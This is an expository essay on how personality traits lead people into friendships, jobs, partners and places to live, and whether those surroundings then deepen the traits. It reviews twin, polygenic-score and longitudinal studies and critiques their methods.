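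Children's early behaviour can predict what kind of friends they will have later. *Prediction of early-onset deviant peer group affiliation* (2006) followed boys from kindergarten and concluded that their behaviour at that age, including hyperactivity, was enough to identify those at high risk of joining a deviant group. The boys were too young to have been influenced by a teenage gang, so this is evidence that the behaviour came first, although a difficult home could have caused both the behaviour and the later friendships.

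Drinking among friends is a stronger test of whether people select their environments, because it is usually attributed to peer pressure. *Alcohol use in adolescent twins and affiliation with substance using peers* (2008) used data on 1,820 pairs of twins and siblings and their same-sex best friends, from three waves of a national American survey. The friends reported their own substance use. After the analysis accounted for genes and shared environment, the friend's use had no influence on the adolescent's drinking in any wave. Teenagers who drink seem to choose each other as friends. The result does not rule out peer pressure altogether, because if two siblings have the same friends, any influence those friends have on both siblings counts as shared environment.

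People can also select friends for one characteristic and ignore the others. In *You are your peers (sort of)*, Khan writes that he was an atheist by the end of high school but spent most of his time with Mormon classmates, because his earlier friends had started using alcohol and marijuana. If the corresponsive principle is right, his Mormon friends should have strengthened his sobriety more than they affected his beliefs.

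The traits that matter for friendship also change as children grow. *The contribution of genetic and environmental influences underlying disordered eating* examined how disordered eating relates to having friends who worry about their weight. Shared and non-shared environments explained the link before or early in puberty, while genes and non-shared environments explained it in mid to late puberty. At the later stage, 38 per cent of the genetic influence on having such friends also influenced disordered eating, so most of what draws girls towards these friends genetically is separate from the genetic influence on disordered eating.

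### What children draw out of their parents

Evocation is easiest to study when the same person reacts to both twins. A mother whose warmth depends only on her own temperament is equally warm to both twins, whether they are identical or fraternal. If the children's genes explain some of the variation in her warmth, something in the children affects how she treats them or how they perceive her treatment.

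Kendler and Baker found twelve studies that used children's reports in this way. Parents' warmth had the highest heritability, at 37 per cent for mothers and 34 per cent for fathers. Protectiveness came next, at 20 to 26 per cent, and control and negativity were lowest, at 12 to 17 per cent. Kendler and Baker suggest that warmth depends on the temperaments of both parent and child, while discipline is more like a social attitude that parents acquire over their lives and try to apply equally to all their children. The saleswoman's parents, for example, might have enjoyed her company more than her shy brother's but given both children the same bedtime.

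Other studies used twins who were parents rather than children. The parents' genes accounted for 35 per cent of the differences in warmth and 19 to 23 per cent of the differences in other kinds of parenting. Both parents' and children's genes therefore affect the relationship. This helps explain why the heritability of relationships is modest, because each study measures the influence of only one person's genes and counts the other person's as part of the "environment".

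Children's reports of their parents may reflect the children more than the parents. Robert Krueger, Kristian Markon and Thomas Bouchard studied how twins separated in infancy recalled the families they grew up in, and found that the heritability of personality could account for the heritability of those memories. Because different parents raised the twins, either both sets of parents reacted to the same temperament in the same way, or that temperament affected how both twins remembered their families.

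One way around this is to ask each twin how the parents treated the other. In a study of 937 people, such reports gave a heritability of 33 per cent for mothers' warmth, 20 per cent for fathers' warmth and 46 per cent for fathers' authoritarian behaviour. Outside observers' ratings gave lower average heritabilities of 14 per cent for mothers' affection, 12 per cent for control and 6 per cent for negativity. In one study of about 186 families, observers rated both mothers and adolescents in conversation. The heritability of adolescents' anger towards their mothers was 27 per cent, but that of the mothers' anger towards them was zero. In these filmed conversations, the teenagers' genes influenced how they behaved towards their mothers but had little effect on the mothers' reactions.

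Evocation seems to increase with age. Among boys aged 11 and 17, genes influenced conflict with parents, regard, involvement and support, and the influence was significantly larger in the older boys. This comparison used parenting as sons and parents experience it, so the same doubts about reporting apply. Given the evidence as a whole, I would not treat the 37 per cent for warmth as established, but 14 per cent is probably too low, for the reasons Kendler and Baker give about short observations.

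### Partners, danger and money

Adults have more choice over their partners than over their parents, but a marriage also depends on how the partner behaves. Two twin studies estimated the heritability of divorce at 29 and 53 per cent, with a weighted average of 35 per cent. Marital quality was less heritable, at 28 per cent for satisfaction, 17 for warmth and 13 for conflict. These figures do not show whether people with certain genes choose unsuitable partners or behave in ways that make suitable ones leave.

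Some people are also more likely than others to end up in danger. Four studies of exposure to traumatic situations, three of civilians and one of the Vietnam War, found heritabilities of 20 to 63 per cent. Traumas that did not involve assault, for which people are less often responsible, were barely heritable.

Income and occupation are harder to study with twins alone, and more recent work uses DNA. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many thousands of people to find variants that are slightly more common among those with a certain outcome. Researchers then add up a person's variants into a polygenic score:

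S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Each effect is tiny, so the effects are useful only when added together.

In the UK Biobank, a large health study, polygenic scores for 28 health-related traits and abilities were tested against people's living circumstances. *Molecular Genetic Contributions to Social Deprivation and Household Income in UK Biobank* reports that 26 of the scores predicted household income and 11 predicted neighbourhood deprivation. They explained only a very small part of the differences, though, and household income includes what a partner earns, so the results are better evidence that such links exist than that they matter much for any one person. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* likewise warns that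 it would be wrong to predict someone's occupational status from a polygenic score alone, and that researchers need to include family and environment.

### Moving house

People can choose where to live, and large biobanks record where participants were born and where they live now. In 2019 Abdel Abdellaoui and colleagues compared people who had left economically deprived areas of Great Britain with people from the same areas who had stayed. The two groups differed genetically on average, most of all in variants associated with staying longer in education. As a result, genetic differences between regions now follow economic ones. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* notes that lower genetic scores for education cluster in disadvantaged coal-mining areas.

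The geographic clustering of polygenic scores is much weaker in some places. Domingue, Rehkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Geographic Clustering of Polygenic Scores at Different Stages of the Life Course*, found that American states accounted for 2 to 4 per cent of the differences in scores for height and smoking, and for relatively little of the differences in other scores. They also found that the average polygenic score for education in a person's state of birth was strongly associated with that person's own education, even after allowing for the person's own score. People may therefore be affected by the genes of those around them, through the schools and expectations those people create.

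Kuznetsov, Metspalu and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic effects on migration behavior contribute to increasing spatial differentiation*, tested the British finding in Estonia. They analysed 183,576 people from a biobank that covers about a fifth of the country's adults. Of these people, 41 per cent lived outside the county where they were born. They compared how well county of birth and county of residence explained scores for 169 traits. Random moves would make the counties more alike. Migration did make them more alike in general ancestry, but it made them differ more on 107 of the scores.

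Regional differences changed most in education scores. County of birth explained 0.50 per cent of the differences in the strongest education score, and county of residence explained 1.53 per cent. People with higher scores had moved to the counties around Tallinn and Tartu, the two largest cities, and people who left those counties for the rest of Estonia had the lowest scores of any group born there. Adjusting for the education score shrank or removed most of the regional differences in other scores, so a single tendency seems to explain most of them.

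### Why comparisons between families mislead

Comparisons between unrelated people confound the effects of a person's own genes with other influences, including the home that their parents' genes helped shape (passive correlation). *The Genome-Wide Study of Human Social Behavior and Its Application in Sociology* describes research in five long-running studies in which mothers' genetic scores for education predicted how far their children went in school, even after controlling for the children's own scores. Some genetic variants are also more common in certain regions for historical reasons. If one region has had better schools for a century, any variant that is more common there will look as if it affects education.

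Suppose each extra point on a polygenic score makes a person 2 percentage points more likely to move to the city because of what she is like. Her parents, who tend to have high scores too, add another 1 percentage point by paying for university. Comparing unrelated people would attribute all 3 percentage points to her genes. Siblings share parents and usually a home, and chance decides which variants each inherits. If one sibling scores one point higher than the other, the parents' contribution cancels out and the siblings' chances of moving differ by 2 percentage points, the only part that reflects selection by the person herself.

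Kuznetsov and colleagues compared siblings born in the same county. Those who had moved to the major cities had higher education scores, on average, than siblings who had stayed elsewhere. County of residence explained 0.14 per cent of the differences between siblings in the strongest education score, about a tenth of the figure for the whole population. Twelve scores passed the statistical test, all related to social status or cognitive skills.

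The fall from 1.53 to 0.14 per cent does not mean that nine-tenths of the original effect was spurious, because siblings who moved to the same region contribute nothing to the comparison and siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. The direct effect is small but real. Kuznetsov and colleagues found the same pattern in people born since the middle of the twentieth century, under Soviet rule and after independence, so it does not seem to depend on a particular set of housing and job markets.

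The education score is not a measure of personality, and Kuznetsov and colleagues treat it only as a proxy for a broader set of genetic differences associated with several traits. People with high scores might move because they are curious, because they are good at exams, or because the universities are in Tallinn and Tartu. The sibling comparison is therefore strong evidence that people's own genes influence where they live, but only weak evidence about which of the Big Five traits, if any, explain the moves.

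## How experience changes traits

Traits lead people into jobs, friendships and cities, but the influence runs both ways only if those surroundings then change the people in them. Because one day at work hardly alters anyone's personality, psychologists explain lasting change as the build-up of many small episodes. They have found it easier to describe that build-up than to show that a particular job or marriage caused the change.

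### From one conversation to a trait

The most detailed account of how experience changes traits is TESSERA, a model that psychologists Cornelia Wrzus and Brent Roberts proposed in *Processes of Personality Development in Adulthood* (2017). The name stands for triggering situations, expectancies, states or state expressions, and reactions. A state is what a person does, thinks or feels at a given moment.

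Suppose a reserved man takes a job in a kitchen showroom because nothing else is on offer. A couple comes in to look at worktops, which is the triggering situation. He expects them to want to be left alone, but he also expects his manager to be annoyed if he ignores them. So he talks to them for ten minutes, which is a more outgoing state than usual for him. They laugh at his joke and he feels pleased with himself. This reaction changes what he expects of the next couple, so he goes over a little sooner. If the first couple had been rude, he might have held back the next time, and the same sequence could have made him more withdrawn.

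After a few hundred couples, he may greet customers automatically. According to Bleidorn and colleagues, his trait will change only if the habit spreads to other kinds of situation. If he avoids everyone except customers, he has only learnt a job, but if he also starts talking to his neighbours and staying longer at parties, he has become more extraverted.

*Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* explains that states at a person's usual level maintain a trait, while states that depart from that level change it. This complicates the corresponsive principle, because people who choose surroundings that suit them will mostly behave there as they always do.

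Suppose the saleswoman usually behaves at about 4 on a five-point scale of sociability, and her reserved colleague at about 2. If selling kitchens requires a 4, the job keeps her trait steady and raises his, so the two become more alike. The job can make her more sociable only if it requires more than her usual level, say 4.5, and even then it has a stronger effect on him. For the gap between people to widen, outgoing people need surroundings that require more sociability than they usually show, and reserved people need surroundings that require less than they usually show.

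Several studies support the idea that repeated behaviour comes before trait change. People who were often in social situations and behaved sociably became more extraverted, empathic behaviour predicted increases in agreeableness, and sticking to a work ethic predicted increases in conscientiousness. These findings don't prove that the behaviour caused the change, since someone who is becoming more outgoing for another reason will also talk to more people.

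How behaviour changes traits is less clear. *Personality Development in Adulthood*, a doctoral dissertation that tested TESSERA, found that people's momentary states contributed to long-term change in their traits. Reflective processes, such as thinking over how one behaved, and associative ones, such as coming to link parties with pleasure, hardly contributed. Practice may matter more than reflection or association, or the measures of those two processes may have been too crude to detect their effects.

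### What a role demands

People also change because a new role requires it. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, summarise the social investment principle as the claim that taking on social roles and committing to them is critical for personality development. Most employers want staff who are punctual, efficient and self-disciplined, so a new employee has many chances and good reasons to practise conscientious behaviour. The principle fits with TESSERA because the role supplies the situations that start the process TESSERA describes.

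Expectations should be clearest for events that most people go through. Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023), in *Life Events and Personality Change*, point out that societies have firm ideas about how graduates and new employees should behave, and that they can easily find others who have done the same thing. A young widow has fewer models to follow. Common events might therefore change people more uniformly.

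Demands that are the same for everyone contribute little to the corresponsive loop. If a showroom opens at nine, a careful employee would have arrived on time anyway, while a careless one has to become more punctual. If both keep the job, the careless employee changes more and the difference between them shrinks. Social investment can explain why young adults become more conscientious on average, but a role deepens the trait that led someone into it only if it rewards her for going further than she already does.

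### Why a change after an event is not proof

Suppose a psychologist finds that people are more conscientious a year after starting their first job. Comparing them with their own earlier scores rules out the simplest kind of selection, in which employers hire people who are already conscientious. But the job may not have caused the change, because most people become more conscientious in their twenties and these employees may have done so anyway. The job may also affect people before it begins. Someone who knows in May that he starts work in September may begin getting up early in June, so his answers to a questionnaire in August would already reflect part of the effect.

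A comparison group helps with ordinary ageing. Bühler and colleagues express change among people who experience an event as:

d_E = (M_post − M_pre) / SD_pre

The change in people who experienced an event is d_E = (M_post − M_pre) / SD_pre, with a small correction for sample size. M_pre and M_post are the group's average scores before and after the event, and SD_pre is the standard deviation beforehand. The change in people who did not experience the event, d_C, is calculated in the same way and subtracted to get d_EC = d_E − d_C. For example, if new employees rise from 3.50 to 3.64 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.7, d_E is 0.20. If people without a new job rise from 3.40 to 3.47, with the same standard deviation, d_C is 0.10. That leaves a d_EC of 0.10, so half of the apparent effect of the job was due to growing up.

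The comparison group may still have differed beforehand from the people who got jobs. Researchers can address this with propensity score matching. They estimate each person's probability of getting a job from earlier information, such as age, education and trait scores, and compare people who had the same probability but different outcomes. This removes only the differences that researchers measured. If they didn't ask about cannabis, for example, they wouldn't know that a young man had just stopped smoking it and his match hadn't.

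Haehner and colleagues instead compared each person with herself, using a fixed-effects model:

Trait = α + β₁D₋₂ + β₂D₋₁ + β₃D₊₁ + β₄D₊₂ + β₅D_later + β₆age + β₇age² + ε

Here α is a constant for each person that accounts for everything about her that stays the same, including her sex, her childhood and whatever has always made her more careful than others. Each D is 1 if the questionnaire falls in a particular period and 0 otherwise, with periods running from two years before the event to more than two years after it. Each β is the change in that period compared with the person's usual level, after allowing for age, and ε is what remains. People who never experienced the event help to estimate the effects of age.

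The terms for the years before the event can detect anticipation, but they cannot distinguish it from a change that led to the event. Haehner and colleagues found that extraversion rose by 0.04 standard deviations in the year before people started a new relationship. Dating may have made them more outgoing, or they may have found a partner because they had become more outgoing.

Identical twins offer another kind of control, because genes and a shared childhood cannot explain why a twin who went into sales differs ten years later from one who went into data entry. But the twins may already have differed when they chose their jobs, perhaps because a friendship at eight made one of them more sociable. Researchers therefore also need the twins' scores from before they took the jobs. Even then, a change in one twin between that first test and the job could explain both her choice and her later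 score. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's also removes much of the real variation and leaves the measurement error, so small effects are easy to miss.

Random assignment controls for selection and for changes already under way, because neither affects who is assigned to an experience. It also controls for anticipation if researchers first measure people before they learn their assignment. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to marriage or widowhood, so most evidence on life events comes from weaker designs.

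### How much people change after life events

Bühler and colleagues pooled 44 studies with 89 samples and 121,187 participants. Every study measured people at least once before and once after one of ten events, on average about two and a half years apart. Haehner and colleagues then analysed the raw data of seven large surveys from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with 196,256 people and at least three personality measurements in each survey. About 12 per cent of participants overlapped.

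The table gives statistically significant changes in the Big Five, in standard deviations, and omits changes of 0.01 or less. The new jobs in the right-hand column include both first jobs and job changes.

| Event | Before to after, Bühler and colleagues | By period, Haehner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First or new job | Conscientiousness +0.28 | Conscientiousness +0.05 after one year, +0.04 after two; emotional stability +0.03 after one and two years; agreeableness +0.03 after one |
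| Graduation | Emotional stability +0.16 | Openness +0.05 in the year before |
| New relationship | Conscientiousness +0.15 | Extraversion +0.04 in the year before |
| Marriage | Openness −0.18 | Agreeableness +0.05 and conscientiousness +0.06 two years before; openness −0.05 in the year after |
| Birth of a child | Extraversion −0.10 | Openness −0.09 after one year, −0.07 after two |
| Separation | None | Agreeableness +0.08 after two years |
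| Divorce | Conscientiousness +0.10 | Conscientiousness −0.09 in the year before; agreeableness +0.08 after one year |
| Widowhood | None | Emotional stability −0.07 two years before, −0.11 one year before; extraversion −0.08 after one year |
| Unemployment | Emotional stability +0.10; conscientiousness −0.06 | Emotional stability −0.06 in the year before |
| Retirement | None | None |

The largest estimate, for conscientiousness after a first job, is equivalent to moving an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. It is based on only 612 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.46. Haehner and colleagues had data on 33,363 people who started a new job, and their estimate of 0.05 would move the same person to the 52nd percentile. The two are not strictly comparable, because a first job probably demands more adjustment than a fourth, but I would trust the smaller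 estimate more as a guide to how much jobs usually change traits.

Some changes in the middle column look like recoveries. People became more conscientious after divorce and more emotionally stable after becoming unemployed, but Haehner and colleagues found that conscientiousness fell by 0.09 in the year before a divorce, and emotional stability by 0.06 in the year before unemployment. If the "before" questionnaire falls in a bad year, a return to normal will look like growth. The same problem may have affected earlier research on widowhood. One study found that people became more emotionally stable after losing a spouse, and another found no change. Stability drops in the two years before the death, perhaps because the spouse is ill, so the result depends on when the researchers first measured it.

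Comparison groups did not solve this. Only a third of the studies that Bühler and colleagues pooled had one, and about four-fifths of those did no matching. Where a comparison group existed, accounting for it reduced the average effect size only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.088. Bühler and colleagues took the correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of estimates as a sign of strong consistency. That seems generous, because the second set is the first with the comparison group's change subtracted, so the two would correlate even if the comparison groups mattered a good deal. For parenthood, Bleidorn and colleagues report that studies with relevant comparison groups found little evidence of any effect on the Big Five.

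The two syntheses also disagree more than their similar conclusions suggest. Haehner and colleagues derived 25 predictions from the earlier synthesis, for the Big Five, self-esteem and life satisfaction, but their overall results did not match these predictions. A few findings held up, mainly that conscientiousness rises after a new job, emotional stability rises after gains at work, and openness falls after marriage. But the fall in openness was no longer significant when they treated all the years after the wedding as one period.

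Life events explained only about 0.04 per cent of the changes within people in the Big Five traits. Extraversion responded least, with 4 per cent of tests reaching significance when chance would produce 1 per cent. But life satisfaction fell by 0.47 standard deviations in the year after a spouse's death, so the surveys could detect a large effect.

Both teams suggest that small effects may add up over a lifetime. But Haehner and colleagues found that the changes were mostly negligible more than two years after the event, as theories of a personal set point (the level to which a trait tends to return) would predict. Many people are still in the same job or marriage by then, so the changes should have grown if those surroundings kept strengthening the trait.

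This is still a weak test of the loop. "A new job" covers both the busy showroom and the silent office, and if one makes people more outgoing and the other less, the average effect will be close to zero. The effect may also depend on what the person was like beforehand. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reviewed 23 studies, with 82,374 participants, of the characteristics that make some people change more than others after the same event. Researchers had tested only a few characteristics, with very different methods, and had not yet found a set that replicates.

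### Programmes and poisons

Programmes designed to change people's behaviour give clearer evidence that traits can change. Bleidorn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of clinical treatments that found lasting changes in traits, sometimes substantial and fairly quick, even though most of the treatments were not aimed at personality. Programmes for people without a disorder, which use goal setting, coaching or smartphone apps, also produced promising results, but researchers followed participants for six months at most.

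People who want to be more extraverted or more conscientious do tend to change in that direction, but wanting to change is not enough. The effective programmes make people carry out tasks that move their behaviour that way. The dissertation on TESSERA is consistent with this, as it found that people's goals to change were barely related to the situations and states they experienced from day to day. Someone who wants to be more outgoing but spends his evenings as before does not get the experiences that would change the trait.

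Participants may also learn to give the answers that the researchers hope for. To address this, *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion* used several kinds of measure to test an eight-week programme on everyday social and emotional behaviour in younger and older adults. Extraversion rose in questionnaires, weekly reports of social behaviour, and an indirect measure of which characteristics people associate with themselves. Emotional stability rose in the questionnaires and weekly reports, but not consistently in the indirect measure. Older adults changed about as much as younger ones, so traits do not seem to become fixed after youth.

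Such programmes support the idea that repeated states can become traits. They provide little evidence about niche-picking, because participants do the opposite, practising what they want to get better at rather than what they already do most. A shy man, for example, might take a course for shy people.

Surroundings that people did not choose can also change their traits. Bleidorn and colleagues describe a study of more than 1.5 million people in which Americans and Europeans who grew up with more lead in the air were less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic as adults. This could reflect poverty, since poorer families often live closer to busy roads. But when the United States cut leaded petrol after the Clean Air Act of 1970, traits improved in the regions where lead fell. Families did not arrange that change, so it is close to a natural experiment. However, lead harms the developing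 brain directly, so the result is not evidence for the slow build-up of habits that TESSERA describes.

### Roommates by lottery

To test whether environments amplify existing traits, researchers would have to randomly assign people to environments that do or don't suit them and see whether the effect depends on the match. Some American universities have come close to doing this by assigning roommates by lottery. Among new students who drank heavily in high school, for example, the lottery places some with another heavy drinker and others with someone who hardly drinks. Any later difference between these two groups must come from the roommates or from chance.

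In 2005 Greg Duncan, Michael Kremer and colleagues reported that, at one such university, men who had been binge drinkers at school drank more if their roommate had been one too. A roommate's past drinking did not seem to affect students who had not been binge drinkers, and the pattern did not appear among women. The same surroundings therefore strongly affected men already inclined to binge drink and had little or no effect on other students.

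The roommate lottery removes selection from the loop, but in ordinary life people often choose whom they live with, which can widen the differences between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy drinkers binge six times a month when they live with another heavy drinker and four times when they live with a light one, while light drinkers binge once a month whoever they live with. If a lottery gives half of the heavy drinkers a roommate like themselves, heavy drinkers average five binges a month, four more than light drinkers. If students choose their own roommates and all the heavy drinkers pair up, they average six, and the gap grows to five.

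The result also fits TESSERA's condition. A heavy drinker who moves in with another drinks more than usual, because each gives the other more occasions to drink than he would have found alone. The American survey of twins, siblings and their best friends found that a friend's drinking had no influence on an adolescent's own. That may be because an effect limited to young men who already drink heavily could easily disappear in an average over everybody.

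Drinking is a habit rather than a Big Five trait, and a student who lives in a room full of beer may drink more without his personality changing. A change in a trait would have to last after he moved out and show up in other parts of his life, such as how impulsively he spends money or how often he misses deadlines.

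## Do environments deepen the traits that led people into them?

In the roommate lottery, roommates were assigned at random, and having a heavy-drinking roommate mainly affected men who already drank heavily. The corresponsive principle predicts a similar pattern for personality when people's traits lead them into their environments. In *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood*, Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003) claimed that the most likely effect of life experience is "to deepen the characteristics that lead people to those experiences in the first place". The claim is about what usually happens, so one exception does not refute it.

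*Personality Development* (Caspi, Roberts and Shiner, 2005) states the principle more generally. If a trait makes people more likely to enter an environment, that environment should strengthen the trait. Suppose selling kitchens makes outgoing people more outgoing, and more punctual by the same amount, although punctuality had nothing to do with their taking the job. That result would fit the 2005 wording but count against the 2003 version, under which most of the change should be in the traits that led people into the job.

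Roberts and colleagues attribute the effect to reward. Surroundings that suit a person feel validating, so she does more of what comes naturally to her. Surroundings that clash with her personality make her unhappy, and she tries to leave them. They give the example of a shy person who has to work in sales or telemarketing.

This explanation relies heavily on people's freedom to leave. According to the TESSERA model, the reserved man in the kitchen showroom should change more than his outgoing colleague, but the job has little time to change him if he resigns after six weeks. If a mortgage keeps him there for ten years, the job may well narrow the gap between him and his colleague.

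### What a test needs

A test of the principle has to compare how well each trait predicts who enters an environment with how well that environment predicts later change in the trait. Like any study of socialisation effects, it needs a comparison group and measurements of the same traits before and after people enter the environment. It also needs many pairs of traits and environments, since a single pair could match by chance.

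The invented figures below concern people who go into sales. The second column is the correlation between a trait at 18 and working in sales at 26. The third is positive if salespeople rose on the trait relative to others with the same score at 18.

| Trait | Trait at 18 and later sales work | Sales work and change in the trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.20 | +0.10 | Match |
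| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.08 | Match |
| Openness | 0 | 0 | Match, but only because there is no effect either way |
| Conscientiousness | 0 | +0.10 | Mismatch: the job changes a trait that did not lead people to it |
| Agreeableness | +0.15 | −0.10 | Mismatch: the job weakens a trait that led people to it |

Here, friendly people tend to get sales jobs, and chasing commission then makes them less friendly. A researcher who looked only at extraversion would conclude that the principle holds. Across all five traits, how strongly a trait led people into the job correlates at only about 0.31 with how much the job then changed that trait. The correlation would be close to 1 if the two were proportional.

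### Young New Zealanders at work

Roberts and colleagues used the Dunedin Study, which began with 1,037 children from Dunedin, New Zealand, born between April 1972 and March 1973. Researchers saw 980 of them at age 26, or 96 per cent of those still alive. The analysis covers the 910 who described their work and were not homemakers.

At 18 and again at 26, participants filled in a personality questionnaire with ten scales, which combine into four broad traits:

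- Negative emotionality combines stress reaction, aggression and alienation, the feeling that other people mistreat and betray you.
- Communal positive emotionality combines well-being and social closeness.
- Agentic positive emotionality combines achievement (working hard and enjoying it) and social potency (being forceful and liking to lead).
- Constraint combines self-control, harm avoidance and traditionalism.

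At 18, 70 per cent of participants were still at school. By 26, 79 per cent worked more than 35 hours a week. The most common job was sales assistant or representative, with 86 people, followed by secretary and bartender, with 23 each.

Interviewers asked the 26-year-olds about their work, and the team turned the answers into seven measures. Occupational attainment covers status, complexity, education, pay and whether the job is clean. Resource power means having a say in hiring, firing and pay. The other five are autonomy, stimulation, satisfaction, involvement (how committed people felt to the job) and financial security.

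The team estimated selection by correlating each trait at 18 with each work measure at 26. To estimate change, they fitted a regression for each pair:

Trait₂₆ = a + b × Trait₁₈ + c × Work₂₆ + e

Here a is a constant, b reflects how far people keep their earlier score, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient c is positive if, among people with the same trait score at 18, those whose work at 26 had more of the characteristic ended up higher on the trait. The table gives some of the results.

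| Work at 26 | Trait | Trait at 18 and later work | Work and change in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational attainment | Alienation | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Financial security | Alienation | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Involvement | Traditionalism | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Involvement | Achievement | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Resource power | Social potency | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Financial security | Aggression | −0.11 | −0.07 |
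| Autonomy | Alienation | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Forceful 18-year-olds were somewhat more likely to be in charge of other people at 26, and those in charge had become more forceful than others who started at the same level. Teenagers who felt mistreated tended to end up in worse jobs, and people in worse jobs kept more of that feeling than people in better jobs. Most of these effects are small by the standards of psychology, where a correlation of 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. The results were similar for men and women.

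Environments can deepen a trait in absolute terms or only relative to other people. Negative emotionality deepened only in the relative sense. It fell in the cohort as a whole, and fastest among people with secure finances. People with money troubles did not become more anxious and angry than they had been at 18, but they calmed down less than their peers. Communal positive emotionality changed in absolute terms. Its average hardly moved because people in high-status jobs became warmer and happier while people in low-status jobs became less so.

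### How close the match was

Roberts and colleagues counted a selection effect and the corresponding change as a match if both were significant or neither was. By this count, 81 of the 98 pairs matched. The correlation between the 98 selection coefficients and the 98 change coefficients was 0.87.

About half of the 81 matches are shared absences. If we count every published coefficient of at least 0.09 as an effect, the pairs divide as follows.

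| | Work went with change in the trait | Work did not go with change in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Trait predicted the work | 38 | 10 |
| Trait did not predict the work | 8 | 42 |

This gives 80 matches, one fewer than Roberts and colleagues counted, probably because of rounding. About 49 pairs would have matched by chance, so the count of 81 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The results still support the principle well. When a trait predicted the work, the same trait changed in 38 of 48 cases (79 per cent), always in the same direction, compared with 8 of 50 (16 per cent) when it did not.

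The 98 pairs are not independent, however, because each broad trait is the sum of two or three narrower scales that are also counted, and people with power at work tend to have autonomy too. Leaving out the four broad traits removes the double counting of traits and barely changes the proportion of matches, which is then 57 of 70.

Part of the correlation of 0.87 arises because pleasant traits go with good jobs and unpleasant traits with bad ones, both before and after people start work. This pattern would produce a high correlation even if good jobs improved every trait equally. We can remove much of its effect by reversing the scores for negative emotionality and its three scales, so that a high score is good on nearly every trait. The correlation then falls to about 0.72, so the match does not depend only on this pattern.

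Measurement error is a more serious problem, because it can produce a corresponsive pattern even when nobody changes. Suppose that alienation is perfectly stable, but that people answer the questionnaire so inconsistently that their scores at 18 and 26 correlate at 0.75, roughly the reliability of the scale. Suppose also that their scores correlate with attainment at −0.32 at both ages. When each variable has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient for work is:

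c = (r₂₆ − r₁₈ × s) / (1 − r₁₈²)

Here r₁₈ and r₂₆ are the correlations between work and the trait score at each age, and s is the correlation between the two trait scores. The result is (−0.32 + 0.24) / 0.90, or about −0.09, even though nobody's alienation has changed. The score at 18 is a noisy measure of alienation, so the regression attributes some of the alienation it misses to the person's job. This false change always has the same sign as the selection effect, and is larger where selection is stronger.

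The actual coefficient for alienation and attainment was −0.17, so error of this kind could account for about half of it. It could account for little of the 0.20 coefficient for achievement and later resource power, because those two correlated at only 0.09, which on the same assumptions would produce a false change of 0.02. Roberts and colleagues suggested that measuring personality only twice may have made them underestimate the links between work and personality change. That is possible, but error in the first measurement can also inflate those links.

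The order of the changes is also unclear, because participants described their jobs and their personalities at the same age. If a woman became more forceful at 22 and was promoted at 24, it would look in the data as if the promotion had made her more forceful. Participants who were having a good week might also have described both their jobs and themselves more favourably.

### The same questionnaire in Iowa

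Le, Donnellan and Conger (2012), in *Personality Development at Work*, repeated the test with up to 442 people from rural Iowa, using a shorter version of the same questionnaire. Participants described their personality at 18 and again at nearly 28, and their working conditions at nearly 26. Because the work questions came two years before the second personality test, a good week could not have influenced both sets of answers, but participants' personalities could still have changed before they started the job.

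The team measured income and five working conditions: how well the job fitted the person's abilities, freedom to make decisions, lack of tension, material benefits, and safety. Pairing these six measures with four broad traits gave 24 pairs. In 20 of them, the selection effect and the trait change had the same sign, and the two sets of coefficients correlated at 0.76. For example, ambitious and assertive 18-year-olds tended to end up in more secure jobs with better benefits, and people in such jobs became more ambitious and assertive.

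This is a replication in another country, which is rare in this kind of research, but the count of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. Le and colleagues compared only the signs of the coefficients, so two tiny coefficients that happened to be positive would count as a match. They also scored all the working conditions so that higher meant better. If pleasant people get better jobs and better jobs make people more pleasant, most of the signs will match, whichever trait led to which job. In a further analysis, they tested 15 cases in which an early trait might have affected the later one through working conditions, and 9 were statistically significant and fitted the principle.

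The Iowa study provides better evidence of selection than of change. The participants' parents also rated their personalities at 18, and these ratings predicted working conditions up to 11 years later, so the link does not depend on the same person describing both personality and work. Most of the links remained when the team controlled for school grades and the family's income, education and occupations. To measure change, however, Le and colleagues relied on what participants said about themselves at 28.

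Not all the links found in Dunedin, New Zealand, appeared in Iowa. Constraint had predicted attainment, satisfaction, involvement and financial security in Dunedin, but in Iowa it had the fewest links with later working conditions, which surprised the researchers. They had measured work differently, so the result could reflect the questions they asked.

### Promotion and military service

The New Zealand and Iowa studies compared many features of jobs. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* concerns one event, a move into a managerial or professional job. Among Australians who did not have such a job in 2005, 247 moved into one by 2009 and 1,710 did not. People one point higher on the seven-point openness scale were 39 per cent more likely to make the move at any given time, after controlling for age, sex, education, time in the occupation and the other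 four traits, none of which predicted the move.

To estimate change, Nieß and Zacher matched people who moved up with people who did not, using their 2005 personality scores and other characteristics. In the matched sample of 687, those who had moved up averaged 4.40 on openness in 2009 and the others 4.18, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly on any other trait. Openness led people into these jobs and was the only trait that differed significantly afterwards, as the principle predicts.

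Matching did not make the two groups identical, though. The researchers accepted differences of up to 0.20 standard deviations in the characteristics they matched on, almost as large as the effect they found. If the people who moved up were already slightly more open in 2005, the job's effect was smaller than 0.21. Average openness in the full survey sample also fell slightly over the four years, from 4.28 to 4.22, so the new job may have helped people maintain their openness rather than deepen it.

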